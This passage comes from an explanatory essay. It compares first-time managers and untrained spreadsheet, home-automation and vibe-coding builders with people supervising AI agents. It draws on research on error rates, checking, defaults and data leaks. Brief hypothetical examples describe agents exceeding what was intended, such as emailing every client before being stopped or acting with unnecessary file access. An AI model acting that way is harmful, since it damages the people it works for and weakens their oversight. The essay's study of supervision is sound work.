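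Other versions of the claim are weaker. Seapoint Center credits the Corporate Executive Board with finding that nearly 60% of first-time managers "underperform" in their first two years. KBRS's *Why Your Organization Needs Accountable Managers* also uses "underperform", but cites a Learning and Development Roundtable study from Gartner. In 2016, LeaderChat's *New Managers* combined the two wordings, saying that 60% "underperform—or fail".

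There probably was a study, but it seems to have been about underperformance. Neither Seapoint Center nor KBRS says how many managers it covered, who judged them or what counted as underperforming. The Corporate Executive Board used "fail" broadly elsewhere. Smith (2015), in *4 common reasons half of all new executives fail*, cites its finding that 50 to 70% of executives fail within 18 months of promotion, but only about 3% "fail spectacularly" and nearly 50% "quietly struggle".

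Leadership IQ's *Executive Failure Rates* reports estimates of managerial failure from 30% to 67% and notes that they mix different definitions of failure. Hill, who followed new managers instead of polling them, writes that the vast majority get through the transition and learn to do the job. The 60% figure can't be used to predict how many people will fail at supervising agents.

### Where the errors fall among the six jobs

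The kinds of mistakes first-time managers make are more useful than their failure rate. Goal setting is one weak point. Blanchard's *Will Your First-Time Managers Sink or Swim* (2017), a training company's survey of more than 500 managers, found that fewer than half said they had been adequately trained to set goals or give feedback. Winona Finch, one of Hill's more successful managers, avoided misunderstandings by repeating back what people told her until everyone was clear. If someone later did something different, she asked why.

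Another common error is for managers to keep doing the work themselves. *It's Not About Me. It's Me & You* (Gentry, 2015), a paper for the Center for Creative Leadership, describes managers who do this because they think their own way is faster and better. Others want to spare their team, like Claire, a project manager who kept new tasks for herself because her team already had too much to do.

Some managers check too much. One person told the Chartered Management Institute about an untrained department head who micromanaged most projects and kept holding meetings on the same points without reaching a decision. Other managers check too little or correct mistakes too late, which fits the workers' complaints about missing feedback.

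| Manager's error | Job it belongs to | The same error with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear assignment | Specifying | Asking for updated page references without naming the file |
| Doing the work oneself | Intervening | Rewriting every draft instead of correcting the instruction |
| Checking too much | Approving and monitoring | Requiring permission for every file the agent opens |
| Checking too little | Monitoring and verifying | Reading only the agent's closing summary |
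| Late correction | Intervening | Stopping the agent after it has emailed every client |

Granting access is missing from the table because new managers seldom have to do it alone. An IT department usually decides which files an employee can open, and a finance department decides how much the employee can spend, so managers get little practice at either decision. Someone who directs an agent on a personal computer makes both, often with one click.

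### Leading teams of AI followers

Weidmann, Xu and Deming tested whether people who lead humans well also lead AI well (*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, 2025). Each of 249 people led six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI followers. About half led the human teams first. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the AI followers.

The teams solved puzzles, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. Each member received eight clues, half of them private. Some clues ruled out an answer (for instance, that the fish had no yellow spotted scales), while others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues within a time limit and divide 100 percentage points among five possible answers. A division closer to the correct one earned a higher score.

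The researchers assigned human followers to leaders at random, so a leader whose teams kept beating expectations was probably contributing to their success. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below average.

Weidmann and colleagues found that people who did well with human teams usually did well with AI teams too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this came from being good at puzzles or typing quickly, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers controlled for those skills and general problem-solving ability.

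With both kinds of team, successful leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and said "we" and "us" more often. Writing more words didn't help. Positive language was about twice as strongly associated with success in human teams as in AI teams. But these five measures together explained only 14% of the variation between leaders of human teams and 8% between leaders of AI teams. The researchers didn't instruct anyone to ask more questions, so the habit may be a sign of a good leader and not the cause of the team's success.

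People who overestimated their own performance were more eager to lead both kinds of team, so workplaces where employees volunteer to run agents have reason for some caution.

The experiment is good evidence that some skill at getting information out of others carries over. It provides much less evidence about preventing damage, because the AI followers only shared clues, so a leader couldn't give them too much access or fail to stop them in time. The researchers also gave GPT-4o instructions similar to those for the human followers, which made the AI and human followers more alike than a file-editing agent and an office worker are.

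### What agents lack, and what they don't mind

Isenberg's traders protected the bank from some of his inexperience by refusing to follow orders unless he gave a reason. Current agents can also refuse some requests or ask questions before they start. But a novice can save time by telling the agent not to ask, as Mollick did for his game, whereas Isenberg could not have stopped his traders from asking.

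A new research assistant who found an unfamiliar syllabus could ask a colleague whether anyone still needed it. An agent can search files or message other agents, but those agents may not know either. It can ask a human colleague only if someone has connected it to email or chat and allowed it to send messages. That connection could prevent a bad guess, but it also gives the agent another way to cause trouble.

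An agent's memory is also less reliable than a person's. A language model doesn't retain conversations between sessions. Many agent products work around this by saving notes and adding them to what the model reads later, so an agent can appear to remember last week when it has only what the software saved and retrieved. A human assistant who is told once never to throw away drafts will probably remember, but a supervisor may have to put that rule in an agent's permanent instructions.

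Agents also have no salary, career or professional reputation to lose. An employee who might be fired for deleting the wrong folder has a strong reason to check first. Training can make a model more cautious about destructive actions, but a supervisor can't add to that caution with the prospect of a bad review.

These differences make an unclear assignment more dangerous with an agent, because a human subordinate is more likely to notice what is missing and fill it in correctly. Late correction is also worse with an agent because it works so fast. A manager might catch an employee's misunderstanding in time at a weekly meeting, but an agent can do its damage within minutes.

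Checking too closely, by contrast, does less harm with agents than with people. CBS News' *The Quick Wins Paradox* describes a call centre supervisor who micromanaged her staff to get more problems solved on the first call. They felt stifled and underappreciated, and within five months the rate had dropped 15%. An agent doesn't become discouraged when someone inspects every step, but the inspection takes up the supervisor's time and attention.

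Taking work back from an agent is also less of a mistake. Gentry objects to taking work back from employees because they see it as a sign that their manager doesn't trust them and they lose a chance to develop, but neither reason applies to an agent. If fixing a paragraph takes less time than explaining what is wrong with it, the supervisor may as well fix it, though someone who makes the same correction every day should change the instruction.

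Learning to supervise may be harder with agents, however. Hill found that people learn to manage mostly on the job, especially from bad experiences, many of which come from subordinates' resistance. Isenberg changed his approach because the traders made the old one uncomfortable. An agent that carries out a poor instruction without complaint gives no such warning, so its supervisor may not notice the mistake until it has done damage. Even people who manage other people improve slowly. In the Blanchard survey, 63% still felt less than effective after six months, and 50% felt somewhat ineffective after a year.

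Agents do remove one obstacle to learning. Few of Hill's new managers asked for help, because they thought a boss should have all the answers, though about half eventually went to their own bosses, often when a crisis was approaching. Supervisors needn't be embarrassed to ask an agent what a command does or which files it plans to delete, but they have to know that the question is worth asking.

### An experiment that could decide

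The puzzle experiment could be extended to followers that take actions. Each participant would supervise several human assistants and several AI agents on similar office tasks, in random order and with disposable copies of the files. Participants would write the instructions, choose which folders the assistants and agents could access, answer requests for approval and decide when the work was finished. Because serious accidents are rare, the experimenters would plant hazards, such as a current syllabus stored beside the old notes. They would count the mistakes in each of the six jobs separately.

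If the people who give human assistants vague instructions also give them to agents, that error carries over. The mistakes people make in granting access to assistants might not predict the ones they make with agents, which would suggest that granting access to agents is a separate skill. The experimenters could also vary at random whether the agents question doubtful instructions and whether they retain corrections. That would show which of these differences from human subordinates matter.

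To test whether management experience helps, the experimenters could also recruit people who had never managed anyone and randomly assign half of them to lead human teams for a few months. The whole group would then supervise agents. If the new managers wrote better instructions than the others but granted just as much unnecessary access, Mollick would be right about delegation, though employers would still need another way to prevent a loss like Baude's.

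## What spreadsheet errors show about untrained builders

People who expect the problem with agents to shrink point to spreadsheets. Office workers have used them for budgets, tax bills and staff rosters since the first spreadsheet program went on sale in 1979. A formula is a small program that takes numbers from some cells, calculates a result and passes it to others. Few people who write formulas have learned how programmers test their work. Researchers have counted spreadsheet users' mistakes since the 1980s, so this is probably the longest record of untrained people using powerful software.

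### How often formulas are wrong

Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected most of the counts of spreadsheet errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for a variety of tasks. On average, 3.9% of the cells contained an error. Inspections of professional software found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, so Panko blames human fallibility and not the spreadsheet program. He also lists 85 spreadsheets in real use that auditors, mostly from commercial firms, had inspected for days at a time. The auditors found errors in 94% of these spreadsheets.

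Powell, Baker and Lawson, three researchers at Dartmouth College's business school, distrust these averages. Their 2008 paper, *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined an earlier version of Panko's list, which gave an average error rate of 5.2% of cells. Most of the list's sources didn't explain what they counted as an error. One source supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the average, and its figure was the share of formulas in first drafts that reviewers had raised "issues" about. The developers then revised those drafts six times on average before finishing them. The other 13 spreadsheets average only about 1.3%. Dropping the same 30 spreadsheets from Panko's later list lowers the 94% figure only to about 91%.

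Powell, Baker and Lawson also ran their own audit, which *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008) describes. They found errors in 47 of 50 working spreadsheets and in 1.79% of some 270,000 formula cells. More than a third of the separate mistakes were numbers typed straight into a formula. Such a formula can still give the right answer today, but it is risky because someone who later updates the tax rate, for example, may miss the copy inside it. Without those cells, the error rate falls to about 1%.

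Aurigemma and Panko reply in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) that the Dartmouth auditors may have missed errors because they spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and never spoke to the people who built them. The two sides also count errors differently. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) counts a mistake once, in the cell where it starts, whereas the 1.79% includes every copy. Even so, the two sides disagree only about whether one formula in 25 is wrong or one in 100.

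### How small chances add up

Even the lower rate is a problem for a long calculation. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) explains that if each formula has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among n formulas is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 linked formulas, that chance is about 63% if p is 1%, and about 98% if p is Panko's 3.9%. For 25 linked formulas with p at 1%, it is still 22%.

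The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, but in practice errors cluster. The average mistake in the Dartmouth audit affected ten cells, because people copy formulas. Someone who misunderstands depreciation may also get several different formulas wrong. If errors cluster in some spreadsheets, more of the others will be free of errors than the calculation predicts.

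People seem to underestimate how quickly the chance of an error grows with the number of cells. In an experiment in Panko's *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), students put the chance of an error in any single cell at 12.5% on average. One of their tasks needed 42 cells, and at that rate the chance of at least one error would be 99.6%. Yet before starting, they put the chance of getting a whole spreadsheet wrong at only about 49%.

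### How many of the errors matter

A spreadsheet can contain an error and still give a usable answer. For Powell, Lawson and Baker's *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), two researchers audited each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, then discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. They raised 381 issues, of which only 117 were errors. Correcting 47 of these changed nothing, often because the wrong cell held the same number as the right one. Most of the rest changed a result by less than 10%, but the largest error was worth more than 100 million dollars.

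Disastrous errors appear to be rarer still. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and American financial reporting law, cites two professional auditors who independently estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one called "show stopper" errors. Estimates of how many spreadsheets are bad therefore depend heavily on which errors are counted.

| What counts as a bad spreadsheet | Share | Source |
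| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive inspection finds any error | 94% of 85 | Panko |
| The builder agrees that there is an error | 16 of 25 | Powell and colleagues |
| Correcting an error changes a number | 11 of 25 | Powell and colleagues |
| It contains a "show stopper" | About 5% | Auditors' estimates in *Sarbanes-Oxley* |

None of these is a reliable figure for spreadsheets in general. The 25 came from volunteers who chose what to submit, and the 5% is an impression from two interviews.

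Powell and colleagues saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets they audited drew up rosters for a medical practice, where a mistake might have given someone two shifts in a row. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions of dollars. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm were free of errors, so errors aren't inevitable.

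Once the researchers pointed to a faulty formula, most builders saw immediately that it was wrong and how to fix it, so the errors seldom came from ignorance. The builders blamed time pressure more than anything else, and most had done no real testing. A habit of testing might have helped them, but more lessons on formulas probably would not have helped much.

### Why builders trust their own work

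People test so little partly because they think their spreadsheets are correct. Panko asked 35 business students working alone to build a two-year income statement and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. When he showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they had succeeded, well over half did. Groups of three did much better, with errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, but they also underestimated their errors, expecting only about half as many.

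Building a spreadsheet can make people more confident. In the second experiment, the students' average estimate of their chance of error fell from 49% before they started to 38% when they finished. Panko explains that people notice and fix some mistakes along the way and take this as evidence of skill, though it doesn't show how many they missed. Skipping a final check also has an immediate benefit, because the work gets done sooner and usually nothing bad happens. He contrasts expert bridge players, who analyse each hand afterwards and judge their own chances well, with blackjack dealers, who don't analyse their hands and judge their chances no better than anyone else.

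Warnings helped a little. In the second experiment, Panko told some of the students what percentage of earlier participants had made errors on the same tasks. Of the 28 warned students, 7 (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 2 of the 27 others (7%). With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Three quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

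Checking finished work is less effective than most people assume. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. In one of them, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than one in ten spotted the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Panko warns that omissions are especially hard to detect. Every formula can look sensible even when something is missing. In a task about pricing a wall, over half the mistakes were omissions, such as forgetting that the crew had two people.

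People find more errors when they check in teams. In one of Panko's studies, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. Software alone was less useful. When the Dartmouth auditors ran automated tests, 90% of the warnings were false alarms, and the tests missed 64% of the faulty cells.

Experience helps, but it doesn't bring the error rate close to zero, and the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. Panko cites research on human error in which beginners make at most about twice as many mistakes as people with more than six months' practice, who then improve little. In his own study with a colleague, students with extensive spreadsheet experience at work made errors at almost the same rate as undergraduates. But Powell and colleagues describe two experiments on spreadsheet inspection, one in which expertise in accounting and spreadsheets helped people find errors, and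 another in which experienced users found far more errors than novices.

### Three costly failures

Professionals were responsible for three of the best-known spreadsheet failures, and in two of them the spreadsheet was only part of the problem.

The first happened at Public Health England, the agency that collected coronavirus test results. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures. According to a news agency report in the Strathspey Herald, an Excel file had reached its maximum size, which stopped an automated process from adding new names. No one had to type a wrong formula for this to happen. The missing check was a simple comparison of the number of results going into the file with the number coming out.

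Everyone who tested positive got their result on time, but the cases reached the contact tracing system late, as the government confirmed in its answer in the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020). In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared areas of England where many cases had gone missing with areas where few had. They associate the delay with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. The estimate assumes that infections and deaths would otherwise have followed similar trends in these areas, but it is a rare attempt to measure how a spreadsheet failure harmed people outside the organisation.

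JPMorgan's failure in 2012 was more complicated. Traders in its chief investment office had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers repay. The bank limited the office's "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business school case study, the office exceeded its limit four days in a row that January. It then switched to a new model that appeared to halve the risk.

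Part of that reduction came from a mistake. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when its author meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives half that, so the market looked half as volatile as it was.

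The analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders, was under pressure to finish, and had never built a model of this kind, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which covers the US Senate's investigation. He was a trained professional but new to this task. Independent testing before the bank relied on the model could have caught the error. Treasury & Risk (2013) puts the trading loss at $6 billion, but nobody can say how much of it the spreadsheet caused. The traders made the bets, and they and their managers disregarded several other risk limits.

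The third case began with *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the result until the two economists sent him their spreadsheet. He saw that a formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

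Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, recalculated Reinhart and Rogoff's average as growth of 2.2%. The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap. Most of it came from missing years of data and from a method that gave a single year in one country as much weight as two decades in another. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error but defended their other choices. No one else had opened the file to check it before publication. No one has measured the harm, because governments had other reasons to cut spending.

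### When Excel turned genes into dates

Biologists' long-running trouble with spreadsheets offers evidence about how to prevent mistakes. Many human genes used to have names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. When someone pasted these names into Excel, the program converted them to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar without warning. It also turned some laboratory identifiers into very large numbers. Once the file was saved, the original text could not always be recovered. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, notes that MARC1 and MARCH1 both become Mar-01, so the tool needs more information to tell them apart.

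Scientists published a warning about this in 2004. In 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* screened the Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had corrupted names. The share was above 20% in *Nature* and some other leading journals, perhaps because their papers come with more and larger data sets. The people who made these files were experts in genes, and so were many of the reviewers and readers who overlooked the dates.

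The 2016 paper got a lot of attention, so it was a good test of whether a warning works. *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up subtitled "Lessons not learned", screened papers published between 2014 and 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of those with gene lists in Excel. The rise is partly because the new screening program also recognised the five-digit numbers Excel uses to store dates. But the errors showed no sign of declining after the warning.

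In 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed the vulnerable ones, so that SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Excel doesn't convert the new names to dates, which protects even biologists who have never heard of the problem. But this helps only with genes that have been renamed, and *Gene name errors* counted 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms. Old names also remain in databases and files. *Gene Updater* checked papers from June 2022 in a selection of journals already known to be affected, and found that 28 of the 81 files with gene names still had date errors.

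In October 2023, Microsoft gave Excel users a setting to switch off the conversion of letters and numbers to dates. Conversion remains on by default, which is probably convenient for most people. But the setting doesn't help biologists who don't know about it, and they are the most likely to lose gene names. No study seems to have separated the effect of the setting from that of renaming the genes. Still, a new name protects everyone who uses it, while nearly two decades of warnings did little.

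### What carries over to agents

The gene case supports the designers' view that removing a hazard is better than warning people about it, at least when the hazard is narrow and easy to describe. It also shows that the work of removing a hazard may fall on people who did not create it. Thousands of laboratories, journals and databases had to adjust to new gene names because a program written for offices wrongly converted the old ones. The program's builder could have prevented the problem much earlier by having it ask before converting a column of text. Someone who gives an agent a list of genes to tidy up could get the same kind of error without being told.

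The research on checking is also relevant to agents. A spreadsheet's builder writes the formulas and catches many slips along the way. Someone who asks an agent for a finished spreadsheet only inspects it, and must first work out what the agent did. The 60% detection rate may therefore be a better guide to that person's difficulties than the 3.9% error rate, which describes mistakes that people made themselves. Neither number applies directly to agents, because they make different errors from people. Agents can also test and repair their own work, so their failures don't simply multiply from step to step as in the 63% calculation.

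A wrong formula does no harm until someone uses the number, and that person often prevents the harm. Some of the builders whom Powell and colleagues interviewed knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and judged the answer close enough. Other people may notice that a total looks odd, or never use the number. These people may be a large part of why the rate of spreadsheet disasters is low. If so, the rate would be higher for agents that act on their own results.

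Error counts also can't show whether untrained people should have had spreadsheets. The audits recorded each file's errors but not the hours it saved, the decisions it improved or the work that nobody would have done without it. They also didn't compare the files with the same calculations done on paper, where people make mistakes too. Panko, who has done much to publicise spreadsheet errors, doesn't want to take spreadsheets away from amateurs, but he thinks developers should spend 20% to 40% of their effort on testing. In an unpublished study, researchers asked spreadsheet developers whether they did this, and the developers typically replied that it would be crazy.

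## Bugs in programs written by people who are not programmers

The spreadsheet developers who thought so much testing would be crazy were using spreadsheets only to work out a budget or a tax bill. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, call this end-user programming, which means writing a program mainly for personal use, to reach a goal in another field. Examples include a teacher's grading spreadsheet, a rule that sorts email, and a script that applies one filter to a hundred photos. The definition depends on the program's purpose, so a professional's throwaway script counts too, but most people who program this way have little experience. Ko and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work.

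### Why they seldom plan or test

Professionals usually write down a program's requirements because they are building it for someone else. End-user programmers tend to keep the requirements in their heads and often discover them while building. Ko and colleagues explain this with a model in which people treat attention as an investment. For example, a museum administrator deciding whether to try a testing tool weighs its likely benefit against the time it takes to learn and the risk that it won't help. Rigorously analyzing a small program can take more effort than writing it again, so skipping the analysis may be sensible.

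Problems start when people keep using a program beyond its original purpose. Users of CoScripter, a tool for automating tasks on the web, regularly copied one another's scripts as starting points, even when the original author had never meant anyone to reuse them. If the author later fixed a mistake, it remained in the copies. Among the volunteers who built disaster relief websites after Hurricane Katrina, one favoured a "loosey goosey" approach to data entry because it gave people the most flexibility. Without checks on what people typed, errors spread into a new database.

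People who test their programs still have to judge whether each result looks right. In the spreadsheet studies that Ko and colleagues review, between 5% and 23% of these judgements were wrong, and people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one.

### A window left open in the rain

Household automation rules are among the simplest programs people write. The user picks a trigger and an action from a menu, such as turning the lights blue when it starts raining. IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and similar services already had millions of users when *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) examined how people understand these rules.

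*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses rules with up to three parts. IF names the trigger that sets the rule off, WHILE adds any conditions that must hold at that moment, and THEN gives the action. Triggers are momentary events, such as "it starts raining", whereas conditions are states that can last for hours, such as "it is raining". In everyday speech, "if it rains" can mean either.

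Suppose a homeowner sets up two rules:

- IF it starts raining, THEN close the window.
- IF the room warms past 75°F, THEN open the window.

The homeowner reads the rain rule as a promise that the window will stay shut in wet weather. One afternoon shows otherwise.

| Time | What happens | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:00 | Rain starts | Closes the window |
| 2:40 | The room warms past 75°F, with rain still falling | Opens the window |
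| 2:40 to 5:00 | Rain continues | Nothing, because the rain started at 2:00 |

Both rules work as written. The homeowner can fix the problem by adding a condition to the heat rule, so that it opens the window only WHILE it is not raining. The window will still stay open if someone opens it by hand in the rain, and software can't tell from the rules alone whether the homeowner wants that.

Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug in trigger-action rules, related to control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people online a series of ready-made rules, half of them with bugs, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, people found it harder to predict the behaviour correctly when the bug was present. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules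 more comprehensible*, report that non-programmers still often misunderstand events. They tested whether clues in the wording could help.

### Repairing the rules

Zhang and colleagues watched 30 people try to repair rules that were almost right, over 84 hours in a simulated house. Each person had five tasks. In four of them, no more than two of the ten people working without special tools repaired the rules completely. Five of the ten completed the easiest task, which only required changing a time from 6:20 pm to 4:00 pm.

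In 21 of this group's 50 sessions, people misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and all 21 sessions failed. Every participant had been taught in a tutorial that IF describes an event. One person wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 pm while the gate was closed, and expected the rule to close the gate as well. Others thought a rule to close a blind at 10 pm would stop a different rule from opening it later.

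People with programming experience did somewhat better overall, although the link was weak. Experience could also hinder them. In a task about a garage door, seven people gave up because they were determined to use a loop, a programming feature that these rules don't have. Six of the seven had programmed before.

The other 20 participants had help from software. Half marked on a timeline when a device had done the wrong thing, and the software proposed repaired rules for them to choose from. This group misunderstood the logic of a rule in 23 sessions, but 14 of those sessions still ended in a correct repair. They spent about 11 minutes on each task, compared with 5 for the people without tools. For the remaining ten, the software inferred what had gone wrong from their corrections, such as closing a blind that had just opened. This was faster, but it helped less with problems that arose while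 the residents were asleep or away, because they made no corrections then.

The tools changed people's job from writing rules to reviewing them, which introduced new errors. In 10 of the 100 sessions with tools, the participant rejected every correct repair the tools offered. One woman turned down a rule that would have kept the blind shut because she thought it would do the opposite. Zhang and colleagues also recorded 46 cases of people misreading the text, for instance taking "above" for "below", but only one among those who worked without tools. They suspect that people read rules less accurately when they didn't write them, and people who review an agent's plan didn't write it either.

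Another approach is to let people state the result they want. A research system called AutoTap takes a requirement such as "the window should never be open while it is raining" and generates or repairs the rules to satisfy it. In its developers' study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote rules. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language could offer much the same advantage if the user thinks of the requirement, but that won't always happen. In an exploratory survey of 447 people, which the US National Science Foundation's repository lists alongside AutoTap, over 90% wrote a suitable requirement for some household scenarios, but nobody did for others.

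### Colouring the cells nobody has tested

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and others at Oregon State University spent years trying to get amateurs to test their work without first teaching them how. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes the group's main method, "What You See Is What You Test". It gives every untested formula cell in a spreadsheet a red border. When users notice that a value is correct, they tick a box in the cell, and the border turns from red through purple towards blue. A bar at the top shows how much of the spreadsheet they have tested.

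The colour of a cell's border depends on how many of its links to other cells the user has tested. Suppose that a grading formula adds extra credit only for students who passed the quiz. A teacher who checks the grade of a student who failed has tested the link to the quiz score, but not the link to the extra credit. The border therefore turns purple, and becomes blue only after the teacher also checks a student who passed. The teacher doesn't need to know the theory behind this. If the teacher can't think of another case to try, a "Help Me Test" button searches for one.

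The group also let users state the range a value should fall in, such as 0 to 8 for the hours someone works on a Monday. Professional programmers call such statements assertions, and many avoid writing them. To interest amateurs, the group used a strategy it called "surprise, explain, reward", which Wilson, Burnett and colleagues tested in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*. The system proposes an obviously bad range, such as -1 to 0 hours for Monday. A curious user who points at it gets a short explanation and a suggestion to correct it. When the user changes the range to 0 to 8, the system circles in red any value outside that range, which may expose a mistake.

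Wilson and colleagues gave 16 business students two faulty spreadsheets without mentioning assertions, but 15 of the students used them anyway. They entered 279 assertions, and 95% matched ones the researchers had worked out in advance. On average, students took more than 13 minutes to enter their first assertion in the first task, but less than 4 minutes in the second. About half of the red circles led to a repair. The study shows that people will use assertions, but it had no comparison group, so we don't know how many more bugs the students fixed because of them.

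Cook and colleagues report that in the group's controlled experiments, people who had the coloured borders tested more thoroughly and made more correct changes to existing spreadsheets than people without them. Adding ready-made assertions helped people find more bugs, and find them faster. People who used the tools also had a more realistic idea of whether their spreadsheets still contained errors. Most participants were business students using an unfamiliar research program.

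Carver, Fisher and Rothermel (2006) addressed two gaps in this work by having people create their own spreadsheets instead of working on an unfamiliar program. The coloured borders made no difference to how correct the finished spreadsheets were, though people needed significantly less effort and liked the help. So the method seems better established for checking and changing an existing spreadsheet than for building a new one, and checking is closer to what an agent's supervisor does.

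The method also relies on users to tick only the cells they have checked. They can turn everything blue by ticking cells they haven't checked, although Ko and colleagues report that this didn't cancel out the benefit in laboratory studies. Because users have to choose to use the tool, it may also miss people who doubt their own ability. In one study Ko and colleagues describe, women had less confidence than men that they could do the task, and they used the unfamiliar debugging features less, even though they understood them equally well. They edited formulas directly instead and introduced more errors.

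Forcing people to respond to notices immediately doesn't seem to help. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a summary of selected studies by the group, includes an experiment on interruptions. The researchers found several reasons to use notices that people could attend to when they were ready, and no reason to use ones that demanded immediate attention.

### Apps that people build by instructing an AI

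Before AI could write code, many amateurs couldn't build even a faulty web application. Ko and colleagues describe interviews with people who could picture a simple one but didn't know how to turn it into a working program. Now amateurs can describe an application to an AI tool such as Lovable or Replit and publish the result, a practice called vibe coding. Strangers may use the program and store personal data in it from its first day.

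In May 2026 RedAccess, an Israeli security company, reported finding about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with four such tools. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026), about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate information. Axios verified several, including an app that showed which of a shipping company's vessels were going to which ports. AnIntent's *Vibe-Coded Apps Are Leaking Corporate and Medical Data Across the Open Web* also describes a British cabinet supplier whose conversations with customers anyone could read unredacted.

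That is about 1.3% of what RedAccess found, a low rate but a large number of leaks. Other measurements give much higher rates because they count something else. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers apps that use Supabase, a hosted database service. The 98% counts flaws of any severity, and the company rated about half of the 6,185 flaws as low in severity or merely informational. It found a critical flaw in 173 of the apps, or 16%, so the rate depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count, as it does with spreadsheet errors. A scanner detected these flaws, and a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has taken the data.

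### The protection nobody asked for

In February 2026 an education app built with Lovable exposed more than 18,000 accounts, according to the blog rentierdigital. The accounts belonged to students and institutions, including the University of California's Berkeley and Davis campuses. The app appeared in Lovable's showcase of users' projects. Its login check locked out legitimate users but didn't stop attackers. The app also lacked row-level security, the database rules that decide which records each person can read or change.

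Someone who has never built a database is unlikely to ask for row-level security, but apps that use Supabase depend on it. Pablo Stanley explains in a newsletter that Supabase automatically gives each table of data a web address. The app contacts that address with a key that sits in the user's browser, where anyone can find it. This is by design, because row-level security is supposed to limit what the key can access, but without it the key gives access to everything.

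An amateur's natural test would miss this security hole. The builder logs in, sees the right records and concludes that the app works. To find the hole, the builder would have to request the data without logging in, using only the public key.

Supabase now turns on row-level security by default for tables created through its dashboard. For tables created with SQL, the standard database language, the builder has to turn it on. Tables that an AI tool creates by writing SQL would therefore lack this protection unless the tool added it. A default of row-level security on every table, however it is created, with no access until someone grants it, would probably have protected the students.

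A stricter default can still fail. Some new apps would look broken because even legitimate users couldn't see their own data, and the quickest fix is a rule that gives everyone access. The security company Wiz found that developers often write access rules that are far too permissive. It also found secret keys for outside services in code that runs in the browser, where strangers can copy them and row-level security doesn't protect them.

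The platform could add an interlock of the kind Norman describes, which would block an app from being published until the platform had tested whether a stranger could read each table. Some tables should be public, such as a list of opening hours, so the platform would sometimes have to ask the app's maker. A teacher can answer "Should anyone on the internet be able to read this list of students?" without knowing what row-level security is.

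### Would a professional have done better?

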